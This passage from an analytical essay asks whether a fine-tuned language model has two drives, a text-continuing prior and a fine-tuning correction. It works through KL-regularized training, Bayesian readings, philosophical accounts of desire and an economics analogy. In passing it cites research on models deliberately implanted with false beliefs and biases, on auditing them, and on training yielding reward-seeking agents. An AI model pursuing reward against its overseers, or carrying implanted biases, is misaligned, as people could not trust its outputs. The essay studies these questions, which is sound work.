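For "Sure", the terms are −0.51, −1.79 and +0.69, which add up to −1.61. The number of terms depends on how many checkpoints the developers saved during training. If they had saved a hundred along the way, the same method would give a hundred corrections, some of which might raise the probability of "Sure" and others lower it.

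A single delta can also be divided. Kocher and colleagues do this in Diff Mining, the method that found groups of tokens in a model trained on false claims about cake baking and Python comments. They arrange the logit differences in a table with a row for each context and a column for each token, then keep only the largest increases in each row and set everything else to zero. Non-negative matrix factorization then approximates each row as a weighted sum of a few lists of tokens, called topics.

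The analyst chooses the number of topics. Kocher and colleagues write that the choice depends on the use case, and that an analyst can also try a range. They used five for this model, which had been trained on two subjects. Three were the topics for baking, programming and capital letters. The fourth consisted mostly of word endings in English and Portuguese, and the fifth was a mixture of words that begin with a space and share a pattern of capitalization. "Cake" was among the ten heaviest tokens in at least four of the five topics, so the divisions were not clean. An optional penalty makes them cleaner by pushing each token toward a single topic, but the analyst then also chooses how sharp the divisions should be.

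The method discards decreases before it looks for topics, so nothing that fine-tuning discouraged can have its own topic. The topics also depend on the text that passes through the models. In the model with 52 implanted biases, multilingual text yielded words for colours, while mathematics problems yielded "odds" and "probability".

An auditor who knew nothing about the training would still learn from the topics that it involved cakes and code. But a request for five topics returns five, so their number isn't evidence of how many motives the model has.

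### The case for the pretrained checkpoint

Someone who defends the two-drive reading can accept all this algebra and still argue that the pretrained checkpoint is a special reference because it is the model's actual ancestor. Fine-tuning started from the checkpoint's parameters and changed them, so the delta from it records a change that really happened. A weather model or a uniform distribution played no such part in the assistant's history. On this view, choosing the checkpoint is no more arbitrary than comparing a patient's weight with their own weight last year rather than with a stranger's.

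The failure of the "wrong" reference in *RewardBench* seems to support this, since a similar model could not replace the reference and the implicit reward therefore depended on a particular relationship between the trained model and its reference. But DPO trains the model to rank replies correctly by the difference between its log-probabilities and those of one chosen reference, so the ranking shows up best in that difference, as expected. The chosen reference is also usually the supervised checkpoint, which has already had some fine-tuning, so any prior that this result singles out is usually not the one the two-drive reading needs.

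Ancestry doesn't single out one reference either, because a model has several ancestors. The Python model that Liu and colleagues used was trained from Llama 2, first on general code and then on Python. In the opening example, the pretrained and timid checkpoints are both ancestors of the final model, and they give deltas of opposite sign for "Sure". Choosing the older one doesn't solve the problem, since pretraining has earlier checkpoints too. The first ancestor is a network with random parameters, which gives every token roughly the same probability. With that network as the reference, the delta is close to the model's own log-probabilities plus a constant.

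A defender could fairly answer that the end of pretraining is a natural place to divide the history, because the goal of training changes there. But instruction fine-tuning keeps the same kind of objective, and the texts can overlap too. Pretraining text can include conversations with assistants, especially if developers collected it from the web after chatbots became popular. A base model trained on many refusals may already predict some. If the pretrained checkpoint in the example had given "Sorry" 0.6 and "Sure" 0.3, instead of the reverse, the delta for "Sorry" would shrink from +0.85 to +0.15. Much of the tendency to refuse would then belong to the prior, which was supposed to be only the drive to continue text. How far this applies to a real model depends on its training data. The overlap needn't erase the difference between the two stages, as Lambert's example of the 2006 president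 shows.

Even if everyone agreed on the right ancestor, a more basic difficulty would remain. A motive is supposed to be something a model has now, whatever its ancestry. If two training runs, one starting from the pretrained checkpoint and one from the timid checkpoint, happened to end with exactly the same parameters, the finished models would respond identically to every prompt. Yet the delta for "Sure", measured from each model's own starting point, would be negative for one model and positive for the other. Identical models can't have opposite motives, so the sign of the delta must reflect their histories.

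Fine-tuning starts with the mechanisms built in pretraining and may leave many of them in place, so the pretrained checkpoint is a sensible place to start looking for a surviving tendency to continue text. But we would have to examine the finished model, not just its training history, to learn whether that tendency survives and whether anything in the network opposes it.

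## If training balanced two terms, do two processes run afterwards?

Another argument for two drives starts from the training objective. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty rewards a model for good replies and penalizes it for departing from a reference distribution. The two terms often favour different replies, and training optimizes for the best compromise. So it is natural to suppose that the finished model still contains one process that seeks reward and another that restrains the first.

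### The best compromise

Take a single prompt, and let m(y) be the probability that a policy gives to the reply y. The objective is

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference
= Σ m(y) r(y) − β Σ m(y) log(m(y)/p(y)),

where Σ means a sum over all possible replies and, as before, r is the reward, p the reference distribution and β the strength of the penalty. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the best policy in a few steps:

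1. Find how fast the objective rises as a reply gets a little more probability. Differentiating gives r(y) − β log(m(y)/p(y)) − β.
2. At the best policy, this rate must be the same for every reply. If it were higher for "Sorry" than for "Sure", moving a little probability from "Sure" to "Sorry" would improve the score. Call the shared rate λ.
3. Set the expression equal to λ and rearrange it to get log(m(y)/p(y)) = r(y)/β − (λ + β)/β.
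4. Raise e to the power of both sides. This gives m(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) × a constant. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the constant is 1/Z, where Z = Σ p(y) exp(r(y)/β).

This is the formula that DPO starts from, with the best policy now written π*:

π*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Many papers write the reference as π_ref, leave out Z, and write π* as proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). This optimal policy is unique because the average reward is linear in m and the penalty curves upward, which gives the objective a single peak.

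Suppose the model can reply to the dubious request only with "Sure", "Sorry" or "Well", a reward model gives 1 point for "Sorry" and 0 for the others, and β = 1.

| Reply | p | r | p × exp(r) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.396 |
| "Sorry" | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.538 |
| "Well" | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.066 |

This policy scores 0.416. The reference scores 0.3, with no penalty, and a policy that always says "Sorry" scores −0.204, because its penalty of 1.204 exceeds its reward. Lowering β to 0.25 reduces the penalty for departing from the reference, which raises the best probability for "Sorry" to 0.96.

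*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this kind of training as preserving the base policy while tilting it by the reward. In the example, "Sure" and "Well" earn the same reward, so "Sure" is still six times as likely as "Well" after training. The formula preserves this ratio, but it doesn't require the base model, or a working copy of it, to keep running inside the new one.

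### One updated belief

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence. The reference is the starting belief, exp(r/β) measures how well each reply fits the evidence, and π* is the updated belief.

The example shows this if we subtract 1 from every reward, which doesn't change the best policy. The exponentials are then 1 for "Sorry" and 0.37 for the other replies, and we can read them as the chance that a judge approves each reply. If the judge approves a reply drawn from the base model, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it was "Sorry" as 0.3 × 1 divided by (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.37), which is 0.54, as in the table.

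A doctor makes the same calculation when a test comes back. Suppose one patient in ten with certain symptoms has a disease, and a positive result is nine times as likely in people who have it as in people who don't. A positive result moves the odds from 1:9 to 1:1. In natural logarithms, the doctor has added 2.20 to −2.20. The sum has two terms, but the doctor now has one belief, that the chance of disease is 50%, and no longer believes it is 10%. On the Bayesian reading, a fine-tuned model likewise has one updated belief rather than two competing drives.

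This interpretation describes the ideal optimum, and real models may work differently. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, separates the mathematical result from the stronger claim that models trained in practice are best seen as conditioned models, meaning predictors that have taken in a piece of evidence. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, call the stronger claim the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis. They find it plausible but uncertain. Fine-tuning might instead produce an agent that pursues high reward, and they think it is very hard to tell which of the two a developer has.

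The Bayesian reading can't prove that a model has only one process, but it does show that we would expect a sum of two terms even from a system with a single belief. The sum is therefore poor evidence of a conflict.

Even the number of terms in the objective depends on how someone writes it. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, show that the whole objective equals

β log Z − β × KL divergence from π*.

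The quantity β log Z is the same for every policy, so a policy can improve its score only by moving closer to one target, π*. In the example, β log Z is 0.416, and the policy that always says "Sorry" has a divergence of 0.620 from π*. Its score is 0.416 − 0.620 = −0.204, the same as before. Korbak and colleagues also fold the penalty into the reward, which again leaves one term. Each policy gets the same score under all these versions, so they can't imply different numbers of processes in the trained model.

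### Objectives, formulas and processes

The argument from training conflates the terms in a training objective, the terms in a formula for a model's outputs, and the processes that run when the finished model writes. The objective is part of the training software, which often computes the KL penalty by running a frozen reference model alongside the model being trained. The formula describes probabilities. The processes are what the computer does when somebody uses the model. Engineers can change any one of these without changing the others.

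Different processes can produce the same outputs. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. One method trains new parameters. Another leaves the base model unchanged and filters its output, discarding unacceptable replies and drawing again. In the example, software could always keep "Sorry" and keep each of the other replies with probability 0.37. The replies it kept would follow π* exactly. This system runs two processes, one that generates replies and one that often rejects them. A network trained to give the same probabilities might contain nothing that resembles the second process.

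*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an ensemble with the same ideal target. A frozen language model supplies token probabilities, and a second network estimates what rewards are likely to follow each token. Software combines the two as the text is generated. In the paper's experiments, a second network with 1 billion parameters could steer a language model with 70 billion.

Suppose an engineer distils this ensemble by training one new network, the student, to reproduce its token probabilities. If the student matched them perfectly, the prior and the delta would be the same numbers as before, although only one network would be running instead of two. The student might have learned to do the two original calculations separately, or it might have merged them. Its probabilities would be the same in both cases, so splitting them into a prior and a delta couldn't show which it had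 done. A real student would make some errors, but small ones wouldn't reveal how it had computed the probabilities.

A different objective can also lead to the same formula. Fan describes a supervised method that draws replies from the reference, weights each one by exp(r/β), and trains a network to predict them. This objective has no KL penalty, but its ideal solution is still π* if the network can represent it.

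In practice, methods with the same ideal target can also produce different results. Zhou and colleagues tested several on a puzzle in which d paths lead out from a central point, and the model must write out the path that reaches a given goal. Ordinary next-token training teaches the model a shortcut: pick a first step at random and follow that path to its end, which succeeds once in d attempts. Two methods that update the language model's own parameters, REINFORCE and RPO, never did better than the shortcut, while Q♯ approached perfect accuracy. The formula for π* describes the result of ideal training, so it may not accurately describe the model that a real training run produces.

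### Training without a penalty

Many recent recipes for reinforcement learning have no KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) drops it on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. *MiMo* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025) also leave it out, and both report that training remained stable. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it because two graphics processors didn't have enough memory for both the model in training and a reference model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty in general, but reports that a weak one, or none, can work better in areas such as mathematics.

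*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) sets β to 0 and notes that recent large open systems have converged on omitting the term. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective then makes no reference to the base model, so only the average reward remains.

The outputs of a model trained without a penalty for moving away from its starting checkpoint can be split into a prior and a delta just as well. Mellum 2's developers took a checkpoint that had already learned from example answers and trained it for 500 steps without such a penalty. Its score on competition mathematics rose from 29.9% to 41.7%, and its rate of harmful replies on one safety test rose from 8.4% to 23.1%. Someone who saw only the delta between the two versions might describe the final model as a compromise between earning reward and staying close to the checkpoint, although the training objective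 had no term for staying close.

One objection is that such training has an implicit penalty, because it starts at the checkpoint, takes small steps and stops after a limited number of them. Hubinger and colleagues count both early stopping and the limit that a common training algorithm puts on each step as implicit KL penalties. They suspect it matters little whether the penalty is explicit or implicit. They cite an experiment in which, at the same distance from the starting model, models trained with an explicit penalty scored higher on the reward used in training but no higher on the true reward it stood in for.

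That may well be right about the outputs. But the step limit in Mellum 2's training compares the model with its own state just before the update, not with the original checkpoint. The final model is near the checkpoint partly because training didn't last long, and it can be near the checkpoint without anything pulling it back there.

A KL penalty can also be used when there is no pretrained model to preserve. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports controlled experiments that trained networks from scratch, with a penalty for departing from the version that had written the latest batch of answers. When the reward was rare and came only at the end, removing this penalty made errors increase during training. The penalty helped, but it can't have preserved a drive to continue text as in pretraining, because these networks had no pretraining.

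### The prior inside the delta

The two-drive reading looks most promising at the ideal optimum, where the delta for a whole reply is

log π*(y) − log p(y) = r(y)/β − log Z.

Since Z is the same for every reply to a prompt, the difference between two replies' deltas depends only on their rewards and β. For whole replies, then, the split appears to put the reference in one part and the reward in the other. This separation does not hold for individual tokens, which are what a language model actually chooses.

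Suppose β = 1, and the reward is 1 for a reply with a good ending and 0 otherwise. The base model starts a reply with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. It reaches a good ending with probability 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B.

To find the probability of A under π*, we add up the probabilities of all the replies that begin with A. For each of them, π* multiplies the base probability by e if the ending is good and by 1 if it isn't, then divides by Z. This gives

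π*(A) = 0.5 × (0.9 × e + 0.1) / Z = 0.5 × 2.546 / Z,
π*(B) = 0.5 × (0.1 × e + 0.9) / Z = 0.5 × 1.172 / Z.

The two probabilities must add up to 1, so Z is 1.859, which gives 0.685 for A and 0.315 for B. The deltas are +0.315 for A and −0.462 for B. The delta is therefore about 0.78 higher for A than for B, although neither token appears in the reward.

The preference for A comes from how the base model tends to finish its replies. If we change only that tendency and keep the reward and β the same, the delta changes too.

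| Base model's chance of a good ending after A | After B | Delta for A minus delta for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.78 |

Zhou and colleagues state the general rule. When the reward comes at the end, the correction for a token is the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the reference model would finish the reply after that token. They criticize two earlier methods for using the plain average reward instead. In the example, the plain average would favour A by 0.80, which is close to the correct value, but the policy it produces is not always the best one.

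Rafailov and colleagues reach an equivalent result in *From r to Q*: β times a token's delta equals the reward for that token plus the change in the value of the text so far. Value here means the best that can still be achieved after allowing for the KL penalty. Cohen and colleagues interpret the same quantity as the change in the log-probability of success when the token is added and the reference model generates the rest. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that a training method needs these values at every point in the text to turn a target for whole replies into separate targets for tokens.

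The token-level delta therefore contains a forecast of what the prior would do next. If a model is rewarded only for correct answers to mathematics problems, and its base model reasons well after "Let" and badly after "Clearly", ideal training will make "Let" more likely as a first word. With another base model, the same reward could have made "Clearly" more likely, so the increase for "Let" need not mean that training created a liking for the word.

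This dependence is compatible with separate processes, since a separate network makes the forecast in Zhou and colleagues' ensemble. But that network learns from replies that the frozen language model has finished, so its contribution also depends on the prior. If we call the delta a second drive, part of what we attribute to it is information about the first.

### Do two terms make two mechanisms likelier?

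A more cautious version of the argument from training is that a two-term objective makes two mechanisms more likely. Fine-tuning starts with a network that already predicts text, and a KL penalty discourages changes that would damage that ability. The way to earn reward with the least penalty might be to leave most of the network's existing computation in place and add a correction.

This is a reasonable hypothesis about networks, and algebra can't refute it. But much of its plausibility comes from the starting point of training, which is the same without a penalty. The penalty depends only on output probabilities, so a network that merged everything into one calculation would incur the same penalty as a network with two separate parts if their outputs were the same.

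Hubinger and colleagues take the KL penalty as a reason to expect one process. They write that if the result of Korbak and colleagues holds in practice, the penalty would be an effective way to keep a fine-tuned model a conditioned predictor. They fear that training could instead produce a different single process. A model might begin by predicting what a very helpful agent would write, and training might then remove everything except the agent's core machinery for pursuing goals.

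*APO* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty on models that handle images as well as text. It found better reasoning without the penalty at most steps of training, but consistently better results on general tests with it. *CARE-RFT* (2026) also found larger gains in mathematics without the penalty, though the penalty helped models stay factual and well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy. It attributes the smaller gains with the penalty to how heavily it penalizes tokens to which the reference model gives a very low probability. For example, raising a token's probability from one in a billion to one half adds about 10 to the KL divergence, so with β = 1 a reward of 1 could never offset it.

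These comparisons show that the penalty affects what a model can do, but not how many mechanisms the model has. Any model that stays closer to its reference should keep more of the reference's abilities, however its network is organized.

A more direct test would train pairs of models from the same base model on the same data, one with the penalty and one without, and stop both at the same KL divergence from the base model. Otherwise the model trained without the penalty might look less like the base model simply because it had moved further. Researchers would then look inside both networks for a part that still computes the base model's prediction and a part that computes the correction, and try to disable each without disturbing the other. If this worked better in the models trained with the penalty, across many pairs, it would be evidence that the training objective had affected the mechanism.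 If it worked equally well in both, the shared starting point would be a better explanation.

As a further control, researchers could use distillation, training a student network from random parameters to copy the finished model's outputs. The student would have neither the checkpoint's history nor a two-term objective. If it also developed two separable parts, the most likely explanation would be that the outputs are easier to compute with two parts.

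## What would make two components two motives?

Two separable parts in a network need not be two motives. A refrigerator has a compressor that cools the food and a lamp that lights it, and removing either leaves the other working, but nobody thinks the refrigerator has two motives. Whether a part is a motive depends on what a motive is, which philosophers have mostly approached through desire. Their accounts differ in ways that affect how many desires a system counts as having.

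### Three accounts of desire

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held account treats desires as dispositions to act. In its simplest version, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. But a woman who stutters is disposed to stutter without desiring to. Philosophers such as Michael Smith therefore prefer a stricter version, in which someone who desires an outcome is disposed to take whatever actions they believe are likely to bring it about. Someone who wants a mango will look in the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend. The woman who stutters won't look for another way to stutter if her speech becomes fluent.

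On this account, we count desires by looking for separate outcomes that a system would pursue by varied means. We also have to make assumptions about its beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker, who defines belief and desire in terms of each other. A man who walks into the kitchen may want tea and believe it is there, or he may want to avoid a guest and believe she is in the living room. We can tell which only from his behaviour in other circumstances.

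A base model's tendency to continue text looks more like the stutter than the search for a mango. The model gives probable text a high probability, but that doesn't show it would do anything else to make its predictions succeed. A model that wanted them to succeed might, for example, steer conversations towards subjects where the next word is easy to guess.

Fred Dretske and Timothy Schroeder connect desire with learning instead. On Schroeder's version, to desire an outcome is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, in which success strengthens whatever led to it. Action and pleasure are normal effects of desire but not part of its nature, so a creature that could neither move nor feel might still have desires. In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) lists this as one of three main accounts, alongside those based on action and on pleasure. The pleasure account would require a model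 to have feelings, and its output probabilities can't establish that it does.

On the reward-based account, a system has one desire for each represented outcome that drives its reward-based learning. During reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever led to it, but the reward usually comes from separate software, and the model doesn't have to represent the rewarded outcome. After training, the parameters no longer change. Unless some learning within a conversation qualifies, the finished model has no desires on this account, which is awkward for the two-drive reading.

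Interpretationists, including Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes good sense on the assumption that it has them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the example of software characters in a simulated town, each combining a language model with a written memory and goals. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers. Little besides the party connects those conversations.

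On Dennett's account, a system has the desires that the best interpretation of its behaviour requires. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) describes his rule of attributing no richer mental states than prediction needs. Frankish calls accounts like this shallow because they require no particular internal structure. Deep accounts treat desires as internal states that cause behaviour, so a researcher could in principle count them by looking inside the network.

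### Four conditions

None of these accounts comes with a ready-made test for a prior and a delta, but together they suggest four conditions:

1. Each part has an aim that someone could state without mentioning the other part.
2. Each part explains behaviour in new contexts.
3. Researchers can change each part while the other's effect stays the same.
4. When the aims diverge, they compete, and the losing one leaves traces.

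If two motives must have separate aims, a component that only corrects the other is not a motive. "Give a correct answer" is a separate aim, but "make the text less like the base model's" is not, because which text satisfies it depends on the base model. If training was ideal, the delta for a whole reply comes close to having a separate aim, because it ranks replies by their reward. But the delta for a single token also includes a forecast of what the base model would write next.

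A system can meet this condition without having two drives. We can describe repeating the first sound of a word without mentioning what the woman who stutters is trying to say, but she has no desire to repeat the sound.

The condition about new contexts excludes explanations fitted after the fact. Anyone can explain a list of actions by inventing a desire for each one. A motive inferred from some prompts should predict what the model does with different prompts, especially ones where its usual way of reaching the goal no longer works.

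In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers need this kind of variation even if they can inspect everything inside a network. Their example is the difference between believing a claim and merely accepting it as a basis for action. An engineer may treat a beam as weak because a collapse would be disastrous, even though she believes it is strong. If the stakes fall, she will stop treating it as weak, but her belief won't change. An internal state that guides action could be either a belief or an acceptance, and Friedman and Duede doubt that current methods of reading such states can distinguish the two.

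Knowledge can meet the condition about new contexts without being a drive. A chess player's desire to win and knowledge of openings both help predict moves in new games, but the knowledge is not a second desire. This matters because Mitchell and colleagues describe the prior as holding knowledge.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division. Five language models rated their motivation for various tasks from 0 to 100, and rated five aspects of it separately. Factor analysis, which summarizes many correlated ratings with a few underlying quantities, grouped interest, challenge and value into a "want" factor, and mastery and fear into an "able" factor. Both factors helped predict overall motivation, and models tended to choose tasks for which they had reported more motivation. The factors had a correlation of 0.66. The data therefore support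 a split into two predictive components, but being able to do a task is not a second motive for doing it.

The requirement of independent change excludes two descriptions of the same thing, such as the inside and outside of a curve, because nobody can bend one and leave the other straight. In a language model, a single token's probability can be a misleading measure of a component's effect. In the example of the dubious request, doubling the delta made "Well" less likely even though its delta was zero. Comparing two tokens avoids this problem. The prior contributes −0.69 to the log-probability of "Sorry" minus that of "Sure", and the delta contributes +1.95. Doubling the delta raises its contribution to +3.89 and leaves the prior's at −0.69. But when software does the doubling, the arithmetic guarantees this result, so a real test has to change something inside the fine-tuned network.

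Even in people, a desire can have less effect on action while seeming as strong as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants a child to do well but is less disposed to help when tired or in a low mood. Similarly, an intervention on a network might stop a motive from affecting the output without changing the motive.

Two components aren't necessarily two drives just because we can change each one separately and the output is a compromise between them. In a shower, we can turn the hot or cold tap without changing the flow from the other, and the water temperature falls between those of the two supplies, but the shower doesn't have two drives.

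The last condition, competition, excludes a system that only switches between behaviours. A clerk who speaks French to French customers and English to English ones has two dispositions that may never conflict. Two aims compete only when both are active and require different actions. A common definition of a desire's strength relies on the same situation: the stronger of two desires is the one an agent would act on, all else being equal, if it believed it couldn't satisfy both.

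A weaker desire can persist after a stronger one wins. Someone who gets up to make breakfast may still long for bed, and might go back if there were nothing else to do. A language model could show something comparable by returning to the losing aim as soon as the obstacle to it is gone. The probability left on a losing token isn't enough to show a second motive, because softmax gives every token some probability.

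Two influences can compete, and the weaker one can leave a trace in the result, without either being a drive. A compass needle near a magnet, for example, settles between the direction of the magnet's pull and that of the Earth's, so the weaker pull still affects where the needle points.

### One aim or one uncertain judgment

A single aim can also involve a trade-off between two goods. Suppose a woman choosing between two flats cares about rent and commuting time only because both use up her free time. With the first flat, she would work 40 hours a month to pay the rent and commute for 20, a total of 60. With the second, she would work 30 hours and commute for 35, a total of 65, so she chooses the first. If her employer then lets her work from home half the time, the totals become 50 and 47.5, and she prefers the second.

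We could say she has one drive for low rent and another for a short commute, but both are means to one end. Philosophers call such desires instrumental. If she also wanted a short commute for its own sake, she might still prefer the first flat after the change.

A language model that aimed only to please its users might likewise write fluent prose and refuse dubious requests for the same reason. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) suggests that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain behaviour that looks inconsistent across conversations. To test for a separate drive towards ordinary text, we could tell the model that a user strongly prefers clumsy, broken sentences. A model with only the drive to please would write them if it could. If the model kept returning to fluent prose, that would be some evidence of a second drive, but the model might instead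 lack the skill to write clumsily.

This test doesn't work if the two goods serve no further end. Someone may value both honesty and kindness for their own sake and weigh them in a single judgment. If the weights are fixed, this person can make the same choices as someone with two drives whose strengths add up, so choices alone can't distinguish the two cases. We would also need to know whether the weights can change separately, and whether anything still favours the rejected option after the judgment is made.

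A spread of probability can also come from one uncertain judgment. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) points out that a language model doesn't start a text committed to a particular set of beliefs. Its text can come to fit one hypothetical author as each new token adds information about who is writing.

Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the next speaker is obliging and a 40% chance that the speaker is cautious. An obliging speaker would begin with "Sure" 90% of the time and a cautious one 15% of the time, and either would otherwise begin with "Sorry". The model's probability for "Sure" is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60, which leaves 0.40 for "Sorry". If the first word is "Sorry", the chance that the speaker is cautious rises from 40% to 85%, and the model will mostly continue as a cautious speaker would.

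More information reduces this sort of division. If an earlier line had identified the speaker as cautious, the probability of "Sure" would have been only 0.15 from the start. A drive to comply should be harder to remove with information about the speaker. It might appear later in the reply, for example if the model refused and then answered anyway. Even this would be ambiguous, because a model can also predict the words of a character torn between two motives, in which case the conflict might belong only to the character.

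### If the two-drive description predicts best

Interpretationists have a serious objection to parts of this test. We say a student wants both to finish a thesis and to go out with friends, and this helps us predict what the student will do on a Friday before a deadline. We don't check for two separate mechanisms in the student's brain. On this view, a language model has two drives if describing it that way predicts its behaviour better and more briefly than any rival description. Requiring separate mechanisms as well would hold models to a standard we don't apply to people.

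*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) argues for this view, starting with pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Most of the pictures show five black bars with varying amounts of random noise. Transmitting a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of it is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone has found that description. How the picture was made doesn't matter, and Dennett produces much the same bars by a very different process.

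Dennett applies the same standard to beliefs and desires. If we throw a brick at someone, we can predict that they will duck, but we could never work this out by tracing the light to their eyes and the signals through their nerves. He also rejects the complaint that such patterns have no causal power. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will probably attract more people in New York than in Tokyo, and its meaning predicts this better than the colour of its letters. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism to language models. On their account, a model's desires can explain its behaviour even when we can also explain how the model works.

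Dennett's argument even allows for one pattern on top of another. He imagines that Jones sees a pattern of bars with a lot of noise, while Brown finds a further pattern in the noise. Suppose they study a model that answers 900 of 1,000 requests and responds to the other 100 by writing more questions. Jones thinks that the model wants to help but makes random errors. Brown thinks that it also has a drive to continue text, which overrides the first drive when a request looks like a page from an exam. Of the 1,000 requests, 100 look like this, and they account for 90 of the 100 errors.

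With Jones's description, someone who already has the requests would need about 469 bits to record which replies were errors, but with Brown's they would need only about 126. If Brown can state the extra rule in fewer than the 343 bits it saves, Brown has found a real pattern.

But the rule "exam pages usually get more questions" saves the same number of bits without mentioning a drive. To justify the word "drive", Brown's description should also predict other behaviour, such as what the model does with half-finished poems, forum threads and computer code. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a similar requirement, the "unity condition", under which talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unifies otherwise disparate episodes.

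The bare split fails even Dennett's standard, because the delta takes as many numbers to write down as the fine-tuned distribution. Dennett discusses a comparable trick in a footnote. We could describe his six pictures very briefly by naming them A to F, but a general system would have to name every possible picture of 900 dots, and each name would take 900 bits.

A sparse delta, like those the Qwen Pilot Team found after reinforcement learning, is more promising. Someone with the base model could describe the trained version briefly, as the same model with some exceptions. That is a real pattern by Dennett's standard, but the pattern is the similarity between the two models. Likewise, the description "five bars, except at dots 57 and 88" has two parts, but the exceptions don't form a second pattern.

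A description with two drives could still predict the model's behavior better than one with a single aim, and an interpretationist would then have good reason to accept it. Dennett thinks two interpretations of a person can be equally reliable overall while making different predictions in particular cases, with no deeper fact to decide between them. If that were true of these two descriptions of a language model, he would deny that there was a correct number of drives. Supporters of deep accounts such as Jerry Fodor's would look for the answer in the network's internal states.

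Too much conflict would also weaken the two-drive reading, because interpretationists look for behaviour that makes sense as the pursuit of goals. Goldstein and Levinstein note that pretraining, fine-tuning and prompts all shape a model's behaviour. They argue that if the result is better described as a "patchwork of competing dispositional sources" than as a coherent set of desires, the case for attributing desires is weaker. Evidence of conflict could therefore suggest that a model has no motives rather than two.

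### If no present model has motives

Some philosophers doubt that language models have any motives. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the models can't plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words literal meaning. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe. Frankish chooses a shallow account because it is generous to language models, but still concludes that they have only a limited range of mental states and perform only one type of intentional action.

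Others leave the question open. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, since a small change in a prompt can greatly change the behaviour. They also note that users supply many of the goals. In favour of the idea, they cite software agents that divide a task into steps, test their code and try again when a plan fails. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) finds that two common ways of arguing against minds in language models do not settle the matter: showing that apparently intelligent behaviour is fragile, and explaining the behaviour by a different causal history.

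If the sceptics are right, the two-drive reading is false as a claim about motives, and a model could not be frustrated when one of its supposed drives was overridden. Even a disposition to pursue something may not be enough to make frustration possible. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate compulsion with a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, who imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off. In compulsion, someone can be disposed to do something without being attracted to it.

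Most of the practical question would remain, however. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the models as having "quasi-desires", a term that lets us discuss their goal-like behaviour without deciding whether the desires are real. We can still apply the same four conditions to ask whether a model has one quasi-desire or two.

A room with a heater set to 22 degrees and an air conditioner set to 19 arguably meets all four. Each device has its own target and responds to new conditions, such as an open window. We can adjust either thermostat separately, and the electricity bill rises when the devices work against each other. Dennett is willing to treat a thermostat as a very simple system with a desire, though not one about anything as specific as rooms or temperatures. The many people who would refuse to call this a desire would still need to know that there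 are two devices, because on a warm day, switching off the heater would let the air conditioner cool the room to 19 degrees.

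## What happened when two-part formulas were tested in psychology and biology?

Researchers have already had a similar dispute about human impatience. Economists describe impatience with a two-parameter formula, and a 2004 brain-imaging study seemed to find a separate brain system for each parameter. Later experiments tested this claim by comparing activity in the supposed systems with people's own valuations, and by disrupting parts of the brain.

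### A formula for impatience

Someone offered $10 today or $11 tomorrow may well take the $10. Offered $10 in a year or $11 in a year and a day, the same person is likely to prefer the $11, although the extra dollar requires one more day of waiting in both cases. The loss of value with waiting is called delay discounting. If every day of delay reduced value by the same proportion, the person would make the same choice both times.

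Quasi-hyperbolic discounting allows the switch. A reward of x is worth x if it comes now and βδ^t·x if it comes after t days, where β and δ are usually a little below 1. For example, β might be 0.8 and δ might be 0.999.

| Choice | Value of $10 | Value of $11 |
|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | $10.00 | $8.79 |
| In 365 or 366 days | $5.55 | $6.10 |

β takes a fifth off everything that isn't immediate, however long the delay, and δ takes off another 0.1% per day. When both rewards are delayed, β applies to both and no longer affects the choice.

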